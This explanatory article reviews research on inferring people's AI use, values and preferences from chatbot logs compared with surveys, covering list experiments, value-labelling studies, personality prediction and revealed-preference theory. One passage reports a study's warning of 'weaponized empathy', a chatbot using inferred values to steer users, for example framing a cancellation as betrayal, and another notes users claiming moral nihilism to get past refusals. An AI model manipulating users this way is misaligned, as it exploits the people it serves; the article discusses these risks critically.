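It is difficult to separate the effects of memory and embarrassment on what people report, but a list experiment, which hides each person's own answer, can help. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a list experiment, a direct question and logs to find out how many workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, had ever used AI to help complete a study. Workers have a reason to deny this, since some studies forbid it.

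| Method | Workers | Had ever used AI on a study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 | 11.3% |
| List experiment | 1,996 | 14.2% |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% |

The list experiment raised the figure by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Embarrassment therefore can't explain much of the gap between 11.3% and 68.4%, unless workers distrusted the list as well.

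Part of the gap exists because the two studies sampled different people. Everyone in the log study used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of survey respondents. But if the weekly users in the survey behaved like those in the log study, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, about 43% of respondents (0.63 × 68.4%) would have used AI on one, far more than said they had.

Forgetting plausibly explains much of the rest. The 408 workers had submitted 712,930 studies, an average of nearly 1,750 each, and had used ChatGPT for only 1% of them. A worker who pasted a single reading question into ChatGPT two years ago could have forgotten it and honestly answered no. Others may have thought that looking up one fact didn't count as using AI "to help complete" a study.

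The 68.4% may also be too high. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one unassisted submission in every 1,000. Over 1,750 submissions, a worker who had never used AI would have a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

of getting at least one false flag. The same error would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the share of submissions that involved AI. Sehgal and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgements on 100 submissions and found good agreement, but a check that small can't rule out an error of one in 1,000. Any figure for people who did something "at least once" has this weakness, including the 92.9% on Character.AI, and it gets worse as the logs get longer.

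In 55.1% of the study's assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. This happened in about one submission in 180, which is too rare to spoil most surveys. But researchers who use survey answers to check their inferences from chat logs will occasionally be checking them against content that ChatGPT supplied.

### What people say about AI at work

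People who remember their chatbot use perfectly can still give answers that differ from the logs if the question covers more than the logs do. Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. One question was what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic calls the answer *reported exposure* and compares it with *observed exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that it already sees people doing with Claude.

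Occupations with high reported exposure tended to have high observed exposure, so workers' reports broadly match the logs on which jobs AI can do most of. But people consistently reported more exposure than the logs showed. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more and because nobody does every task in their occupation. A simpler reason is that the survey asked what AI *could* do. A translator may believe that AI could translate nearly everything and still prefer to work by hand. Claude's logs also leave out what people do with other companies' chatbots.

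The survey also shows how easily researchers could misjudge people's jobs by looking only at their requests. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic thinks managers mostly use Claude for other things, and many respondents said that AI lacks the judgement needed for management. Researchers relying on requests alone would miss most of the managers and probably take them for analysts or programmers.

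Attitudes are harder still to guess from behaviour. Anthropic measured how often each person handed Claude a whole task with little further input. The people who delegated most expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but they were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding new work, and about how meaningful their work would be. Someone who saw only their transcripts might guess that they were the most worried about losing their jobs, since they had watched AI do their work.

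People who already like AI may delegate more. The result barely changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, but early adoption is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample is also far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A typist who hands everything to Claude because her employer insists may feel very differently about her prospects than an enthusiast does. Their sessions could look much the same, so the only way to find out is to ask her.

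### A weekly log rate and an annual survey rate

Comparisons between logs and surveys can also mislead because the two cover different periods. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. SAMHSA (2026), the US government agency for mental health and substance use, reports that 1.8% of American adults made a suicide plan in the past year. The survey figure is 12 times as high, but it covers a year rather than a week, so the gap doesn't show that most people who make such plans never mention them to ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT's users are at unusually low risk.

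Neither conclusion follows, because one figure covers a week and the other a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that the same people use ChatGPT every week and that the weekly rate stays at 0.15%. The share of users who show these signs at some point in the year is then

52 × 0.15% ÷ (average number of weeks in which each affected person shows them).

| Weeks per affected person | Share of users over the year |
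|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 4.3 | 1.8% |
| 12 | 0.65% |
| 52 | 0.15% |

The same weekly figure could correspond to an annual rate anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%. The annual rate would match the American survey's if each affected person showed signs in a little over four weeks of the year. If most of them showed signs in only one week, ChatGPT's annual rate would be about four times the survey's. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the same people appear from week to week, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's annual rate is higher or lower than the survey's. People also start and stop using ChatGPT during the year, which makes the conversion harder.

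The populations also differ, since ChatGPT has users all over the world and the United States may not be a good guide to them. According to *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, World Health Organization surveys from 2001 to 2007 found that about 2% of people in both richer and poorer countries had thought about suicide in the past year. SAMHSA estimates that 5.3% of American adults seriously considered suicide in 2025. The WHO surveys are nearly 20 years older, so some of the difference may reflect changes over time.

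The two figures also measure different things. The survey counts people who made a plan and are willing to tell a researcher so. The log figure counts people whose messages a classifier flags as planning or intent. That could include someone who never made a plan, and it would leave out someone who made one without telling ChatGPT.

Classifier errors matter a great deal when cases are this rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users really wrote about suicidal plans that week, and the classifier finds 80 of them but wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, or about 70 people. It flags 150 people in total, or 0.15%, and nearly half of them are mistakes. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small changes in measurement can have a large effect on its figures, so a later rise or fall in the 0.15%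 might come from a new classifier.

A fair comparison would need a count of distinct users in one country over a full year, and a check on how many of the flagged conversations were genuine. Better still, researchers could ask a sample of those users the survey's question, with their consent, and compare each answer with that person's conversations from the same 12 months.

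## Can a model read a person's values from their conversations?

A model that reads transcripts has direct evidence only of the values people express. A person *expresses* a value by writing something that states or implies it, such as "keep it polite." They *hold* the value if they use it as a standard repeatedly, including in situations that never come up in a chat. People don't hold every value they express, and they never express some of the values they do hold. This makes values harder to check than whether someone has made a suicide plan or used AI at work, which researchers can ask about in a survey and look for in the person's chats.

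### From text to a profile

Researchers usually start by giving a language model a transcript and asking it to label the values the user expresses, such as "family bonds" or "efficiency." Thousands of conversations produce thousands of labels, many of them near-synonyms, so a program groups similar ones, much as Clio does with summaries of conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) grouped 3,307 labels for the values that Claude expressed into 266 groups, then 26, then five.

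These labels describe conversations. To describe a person, researchers need scores on a fixed list of values and something to compare the scores with. One widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. His original theory had ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, proposed a more detailed version, which has 19:

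| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to you, being dependable, concern for equality, nature, tolerance |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through wealth, face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, obeying rules, not upsetting others, tradition, humility |

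The theory treats the groups as two pairs of opposites. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and concern for others conflicts with self-enhancement.

The matching test is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One of them, as *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports, is "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often correct for this:

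score for a value = average of its 3 ratings − average of all 57 ratings.

A person who averages 5 on achievement and 4.5 overall scores +0.5. Another who averages 4 on achievement and 3 overall scores +1, so they give achievement a higher priority despite rating it lower. People rarely compare their values like this in a chat.

### A month of casual chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could fill in this questionnaire on people's behalf. They recruited 20 people through personal and professional networks to chat with "Day," a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to talk like a good friend, and the instructions didn't mention values. The participants were in their twenties and came from 15 cultural backgrounds. On average, they sent 159 messages over 24 days.

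A model then worked through each person's chats a few messages at a time, picking out topics and placing them on a map under headings such as work, people and leisure. It found about 110 topics per person. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages behind it and the model's reasoning. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, although one pointed out that it would mostly show her job if she kept talking about it.

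The model also answered all 57 questions as if it were the participant, and gave a reason for each answer. It matched the participant's own rating exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if two-thirds of someone's ratings are 4, 5 or 6, a program that always answers 5 will be within one point 67% of the time.

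Yun and colleagues also report a version of kappa that gives more weight to large errors. As before, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 |

The average kappa across the 19 values is only about 0.25. On self-direction of thought, the model's ratings were usually close to the participants' but didn't distinguish one participant from another. Probably nearly all of these students and young professionals say they value forming their own ideas. Each participant's three ratings for that value were also barely consistent with each other, so the model had little to match.

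Overall, the model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at about 0.58. Some of that correlation may come from priorities that most people share, such as putting kindness above power.

Some of the model's errors came from treating a topic's absence, a passing remark or a game as evidence of a person's lasting values. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated being wealthy 5, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. A third liked to provoke Day to see how it would react, and the model took this as a desire for power over people.

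A model can sometimes rate a value correctly even when the person never discusses it. For another participant, the model correctly gave national stability a 5, based on his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model by now, and a newer one would probably infer less from a kebab. But even a perfect model couldn't identify a value if the chats contained no evidence of it.

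The questionnaire results contained errors too. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread some questions. Another, who is Korean, thought Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. A woman had rated caring for nature 5, while the model gave it a 2. She accepted that she cared a lot but did little about it. Whether the model was wrong about her depends on whether someone can hold a value without acting on it.

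### When the explanation persuades

The participant with the missing national security value read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, and began to agree with it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have stopped recognizing a value he holds because the explanation was fluent. This is a problem for checking any inferred value by asking the person to confirm it.

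By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's perceptions and say it doesn't verify the model's accuracy. They warn of "weaponized empathy," in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to steer them. If a chatbot has inferred that someone values loyalty, for example, it could describe cancelling a subscription as a betrayal. They recommend showing people the reasons against an inference, how uncertain it is and the messages it is based on.

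Another part of the study suggests that a model's answer can seem to share a person's values because it sounds like them. A model gave four answers to each of several questions, such as what the wealthy owe society, and participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 0% to 100%. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, answers based on their questionnaire scores 73%, answers based on random values 51% and deliberately opposite answers 35%. The chat-based answers averaged only four points higher than those based on the 19 questionnaire scores, and the ratings didn't separate an answer's content from its style.

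### What Claude's users say they value

*Values in the Wild* covers far more people but has no questionnaire to check its results against. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A model then labelled Claude's values from both its statements and its choices, but labelled users' values only when they stated them explicitly. A user who said they wanted a reunion to strengthen family bonds would get the label "family bonds," but the model wouldn't infer a concern for poorer relatives from a question about a cheap campsite.

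The model found 2,483 different user values. The most common were authenticity (3.8% of subjective conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%). But 54.9% of the subjective conversations contained no user values. If the factual conversations also contained none, about a fifth of the original 700,000 included a stated value.

"Authenticity" came up most in writing marketing content, fiction and material for career advancement, so many of these users probably wanted text that *sounded* authentic rather than expressing a personal ideal. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a WildChat user asks for shorter titles for artificial cakes and vegetables and gets the labels "clarity," "conciseness" and "efficiency." These labels reasonably describe what the person wanted from the titles, but they are weak evidence of how the person lives.

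Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and judged the labels for users' values acceptable in 93.8% of cases (±5.6 points). Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other. More importantly, the reviewers checked the labels against the text, so the 93.8% doesn't measure how often users hold the values attributed to them.

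A separate prompt classified how Claude responded. It also counted values that users strongly implied, which raised the share of conversations with a user value from 45.1% to 64.3%. Claude supported the user's values in about two-thirds of those conversations and resisted them in about one in twelve. Claude tended to resist most strongly when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism," often while trying to get harmful or explicit content.

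Huang and colleagues also measured *mirroring*, where the user and Claude express the same value. It occurred in 20.1% of the supportive conversations in which the user expressed a value, and in 1.2% of those where Claude strongly resisted. The data don't show who expressed the value first, so some users may have picked up a word like "boundaries" from Claude.

### Whose value is it?

Much of what people type into chatbots is for or about someone else, which makes it hard to infer their own values from it. A cover letter expresses what the applicant thinks the employer values, and a charity's fundraiser may write appeals for a cause she doesn't care about. Novelists write opinions for characters whose values they may not share, and students argue for whichever side of a debate their teacher assigns. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with role-play on Character.AI. People also paste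 in messages from a boss or a former partner, and a classifier could mistake the sender's values for the user's.

Huang and colleagues told their model to ignore text that users had submitted for editing but hadn't written. This helps with quotations, but not with a user's own instruction to "make it sound heartfelt," which may not reflect the user's values. People who test a chatbot create a similar problem. Someone who writes that morality is an illusion may believe it, or may have read online that saying so gets past Claude's refusals.

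The chatbot can also introduce a value that a model then attributes to the person. Day, the chatbot, told one participant that they had become so good at reading what others wanted that they had lost touch with their own preferences. If the participant had replied "yeah, exactly," a model could have recorded that they longed for independence, even though the words were Day's.

Large samples don't necessarily fix these errors, because ghostwriting is more common in some jobs than in others. A group with many marketing staff will seem to value authenticity because its members write advertisements that appeal to it.

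One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how much can depend on who is typing. A WildChat user asks the chatbot to prove that foreign exchange trading is haram, or forbidden in Islam. The chatbot explains that scholars disagree. The user insists that it is haram and asks for "something that can be written by human and trustworthy." The model labels the user's values as "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence." At least three kinds of people could have written these messages:

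| Possible writer | What "trustworthy" would mean | What the writer may value |
|---|---|---|
| A Muslim who wants a brother to stop trading | Faithful to Islamic sources | Religious law, and the brother's welfare |
| A freelancer with an article to deliver | Convincing to the client's readers | Earning a living; religion unknown |
| Someone testing whether the chatbot will take sides | Free of hedging | Perhaps frankness, or neutrality |

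The labels fit the first writer but could be wrong about the other two. The request for text that a human could have written suggests a freelancer, but a believer who wanted to post the argument online might ask for the same thing. Twenty other requests for articles on unrelated subjects would be strong evidence of a freelancer, but most WildChat users have only one conversation. A reviewer who saw only this conversation could reasonably approve the labels whichever of the three writers had sent it.

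### Does a chat history beat a guess from demographics?

Researchers have tested predictions of personality more often than predictions of values. They usually measure the Big Five traits, which are agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess these traits from Facebook posts. The guesses had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own reports.

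How well a model can infer personality depends heavily on the kind of conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports a correlation between guesses and traits of 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out information about personality and 0.22 when it aimed for a natural conversation. If traits and guesses both follow a bell curve, a model would rank two people correctly on a trait about 65% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second. The guesses were worst when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant, as most of the chatbots whose logs companies hold do.

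Models do better when people talk about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues used spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, which are much more personal than a request for a spreadsheet formula. They found that models' scores matched self-reports about as well as established benchmarks.

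In the largest test on real chatbot histories covered here, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort users into three categories for each personality trait. Accuracy reached 61% at best, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, and improved with longer histories. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline, or to about 48% if the baseline was one in three.

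Cögendez and colleagues compare their model with random guessing, which is easy to beat. A company may already know a user's age, sex and country, and these can predict many attitudes without the chats. Research on *digital twins*, models that answer questions as a particular person would, does include a comparison with predictions from such demographic facts, although the twins learn from interviews or surveys instead of chats.

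Results are mixed on whether detailed information about a person helps a model predict their answers better than demographics alone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier digital twins, models that simulate particular people, answering questions from the General Social Survey. Their accuracy was 0.74 with demographics alone, 0.83 with an interview and 0.86 with an interview plus survey answers. A score of 1 would mean that the twins predicted people's answers as well as people repeated them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which used a different measure of accuracy, twins scored 0.748 with detailed information about each person and 0.746 with only demographics, a difference that could easily be chance.

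However, the detailed twins in the second study were somewhat better at ranking people. A twin that always gives a typical answer will rarely be far off, so it can have high accuracy without capturing how people differ. The model in *AI and My Values* did much the same on self-direction of thought.

More data may not help unless the model can tell which parts matter. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used a dataset with 500 survey answers from each of more than 2,000 people and 88 further answers to predict. Of the methods given all 500 answers, no other beat gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, in both rounds of testing. Chat histories are probably harder still to use, because survey designers choose questions that reveal something about people, while most of a chat history may be recipes and error messages.

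Researchers can also test a profile by using it to predict what the person does next. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) have a model summarize a user's preferences from past choices, then have a model use the summary to predict a later choice. They discard summaries that lead to wrong predictions. This avoids the questionnaire's problems, but a summary can help predict choices without explaining them. "Prefers polite replies" may be equally accurate for a courteous person and for someone whose job is answering complaints for an airline.

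## Can preferences be inferred from logged behaviour at all?

Economists inferred preferences from people's choices long before AI developers did. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson.

### What a purchase can reveal

The standard case is shopping, where an economist observes the prices, the shopper's budget and what the shopper buys. The economist assumes that the shopper has a fixed ranking of possible baskets, prefers more to less, and buys the highest-ranked basket they can afford. Real purchases can contradict these assumptions. Suppose a shopper spends £10 on fruit each week:

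| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought four apples and two pears with £2 to spare, so they must prefer two apples and four pears. In week 2, they could have bought two apples and four pears with £2 to spare, so they must have the opposite preference, and no fixed ranking fits both weeks.

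*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out Afriat's theorem, which extends this test to any number of purchases. If the purchases contain no such contradictions, at least one *utility function*, a score for every possible basket, would explain everything the shopper bought, and usually many would. The scores only rank the baskets, so we can't tell from the purchases whether the shopper likes one basket slightly more or far more than another.

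The test works only if the economist knows what the shopper could have bought. If the shop had just two apples left in week 1, there is no contradiction, because the shopper couldn't have bought four. And if a shop sells only one thing, the economist learns nothing about the shopper's priorities from purchases, since anyone who wants more of it will buy as much as they can afford.

### The options a log leaves out

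A search log records what a user clicked, but not all the alternatives they had or the constraints they faced. Even if it lists the results they skipped, they may not have scrolled far enough to see them all. The more important alternatives are outside the search engine. Someone who searches for "cheap divorce lawyer" may have considered mediation and rejected it, or may never have heard of it. They may care more about saving money than about hiring someone experienced, or they may have no money to spare.

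Chat transcripts are better evidence of preferences when the user compares two drafts, or when a site like Chatbot Arena shows two answers and asks which is better. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study choices between known pairs like these. They prove that, under some technical conditions, an experimenter who offers someone enough randomly drawn pairs can get as close as she likes to the person's true ranking. The person can make mistakes, as long as they choose the option they prefer more than half the time. But the experimenter has to rule out some possible preferences in advance, such as indifference between all the options, which is consistent with any set of choices.

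Chatbot users decide what to ask, so they don't face randomly drawn pairs of options. A person who never needs a reference letter never has to choose between an honest one and a flattering one, however long their chat history is.

### The noisy-choice model

Researchers in preference learning usually allow for mistakes by assuming that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*R*). Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Written out in full, it is

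*P*(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β*R*(*b*)) over every available option *b*).

- *P*(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*.
- *R*(*a*) is the *reward* of option *a*, meaning how much the person values it.
- β is how reliably the person chooses what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

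The sum includes every available option, so this model also needs the list of rejected alternatives that logs lack.

Economists use the same formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, which Rust extended in 1987 to choices made over time. In the economists' version, people choose perfectly, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything that affects them. Some machine-learning researchers instead treat the randomness as mistakes by the person choosing. If a user picks the blunt draft one time in five because some landlords deserve it, a developer would be wrong to build a model that "corrects" those choices.

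With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

ln(*P*(A) ÷ *P*(B)) = β × (*R*(A) − *R*(B)).

Suppose a tenant chooses a polite draft over a blunt one 80% of the time. The ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, and ln 4 is about 1.386, so β multiplied by the difference in reward must equal 1.386. All of these combinations fit equally well:

| β | Reward of polite minus reward of blunt | What it would mean |
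|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | The tenant prefers polite letters and chooses rather carelessly |
| 2 | 0.693 | The tenant has half as strong a preference and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1.386 | The tenant prefers blunt letters and tends to choose what they like less |

For one person, the difference between β = 1 and β = 2 is mostly a matter of units, because both imply that the tenant prefers polite letters. It matters when a developer has to weigh one user's wishes against another's, since a careful person with a mild preference can make the same choices as a careless person with a strong one. β = −1 would imply that the tenant wants the opposite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude this case by requiring β to be zero or more, which is a sensible assumption, though nothing in the tenant's choices supports it.

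### Preferences or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is not specific to this formula. The paper models a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions and has to work out both parts from them.

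Any reward function at all fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed actions. Three explanations therefore fit everything a person ever does:

- The person wants nothing and acts mechanically.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and always fails.

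Suppose someone asks a chatbot every January for help giving up smoking and searches for a late-night tobacconist every February. The logs fit two explanations equally well. One is that this person wants to quit and sometimes gives in, which is what most people would say. The other is that they want to quit in January and smoke in February, and never make a mistake.

Watching someone for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If an AI system acts for someone without assuming anything about their rationality, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

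When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each adds only a short instruction to that description, such as "the person wants whatever they do."

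A sensible explanation needs much more detail, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of those buyers would have to include the size of the bias for each product, so Occam's razor would favour the simpler, absurd explanations.

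Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and their measure of complexity, program length, depends on the programming language. Their result about reversed preferences is firmer. We can reverse everything the person wants in any sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore can't rule out the explanation that the tenant secretly prefers blunt letters.

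None of this matters to a company that only wants to predict clicks. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories always make the same predictions, people can predict equally well with either. But a system meant to help the tenant has to know which letter the tenant wants, and two explanations that make the same predictions can give opposite answers.

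### Assumptions, evidence and varied choices

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but many are hard to dispute, such as the assumptions that people usually want to avoid pain and that they choose what they want more often than not.

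Inference from behaviour can work well when the assumptions are safe and the options are known. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. A road map shows the alternative routes, and it is safe to assume that most travellers want to reach their destination. A chat log doesn't show what alternatives the user had, and people open a chatbot for many different reasons.

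Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the winning cards. Her action is the same either way, but knowing whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob would suggest which she wants. Chat transcripts sometimes contain this kind of reasoning, as when a user explains why a draft is wrong. Developers can also combine logs with what people say when asked.

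Another approach is to observe the same person in different situations. Suppose the tenant gets a £2 discount for accepting the blunt draft and then chooses each draft half the time. The polite draft must be worth £2 more to them than the blunt one, whether β is 1 or 2. The reversed explanation still fits only if the tenant dislikes money as well as politeness. If we make the ordinary assumption that people like money, we can rule that explanation out and conclude that the tenant prefers the polite draft.

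Rawat and Rust cite a more general proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards, up to a constant. The proof depends on the choice model being correct, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who make no such assumption. Ordinary logs rarely contain discounts, but they do show effort. A user who rewrites a prompt four times to make a letter more polite has given up several minutes for it, which is better evidence of a preference than accepting the first draft.

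### When a mistaken belief looks like a preference

People choose based on what they *think* each option will do. Suppose someone with flu searches for "buy antibiotics online." Antibiotics don't work against flu because it is caused by a virus, but this person believes the drugs would raise their chance of a quick recovery from 30% to 80%. They value a quick recovery at 10 points and would give up 1 point to avoid the side effects.

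| | Gain from quicker recovery | Side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person believes | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −1 | +4 |
| What is true | 0 × 10 = 0 | −1 | −1 |

The search makes sense given the belief. But a model that assumes people's beliefs are correct can explain the choice of an option worth −1 only as a random error or as a sign that the person likes taking antibiotics for their own sake. If many people share the mistake, more data will strengthen the second explanation. The model might then direct people to online pharmacies, when they would be better served by learning that antibiotics won't help.

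Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Researchers can instead make an assumption about what people want and infer what they believe. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred their beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. Researchers could likewise assume that people with flu want to get better, and treat a search for antibiotics as evidence that they falsely believe antibiotics will help. They can't infer both the desire and the belief from the search alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines a more general form of the problem, in which researchers can only partly infer an agent's beliefs about the world from its behaviour.

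A chat transcript may solve the problem if the user states the belief behind a request, as in "I need antibiotics to kill this flu." The chatbot can then correct the belief. If the user stops asking for antibiotics after the correction, they probably wanted to recover rather than to take a particular drug.

People can be wrong about their own tastes, too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who watches several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices reflect poor guesses about what they would enjoy. If the person's mistakes become rare enough over time, an observer can work out which option they like best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much they value the other options. That requires a stronger assumption, such as that the person's choices gradually come to follow the noisy-choice formula with a known β. Someone's first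 month with a chatbot may therefore be weak evidence of how they want to use it.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

A person can also know exactly what an option will do, choose it and wish they hadn't. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

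Their model applies this to someone looking at a series of posts or videos. It divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
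- *p* is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

The user first views items that the reflective self wants. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user keeps going until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. On average,

items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*).

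In both formulas, the first part comes from items the reflective self wanted and the second from items viewed only on impulse. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results are:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
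| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform's logs show how many items a user views but not the net benefit to the user. A rise from five items to eight could mean that the user is much better off or much worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, the user views more and more until, at ten items, the net benefit falls to zero and the user quits. The logs would show what looks like steady success, then a sudden departure with no obvious cause. This happens even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

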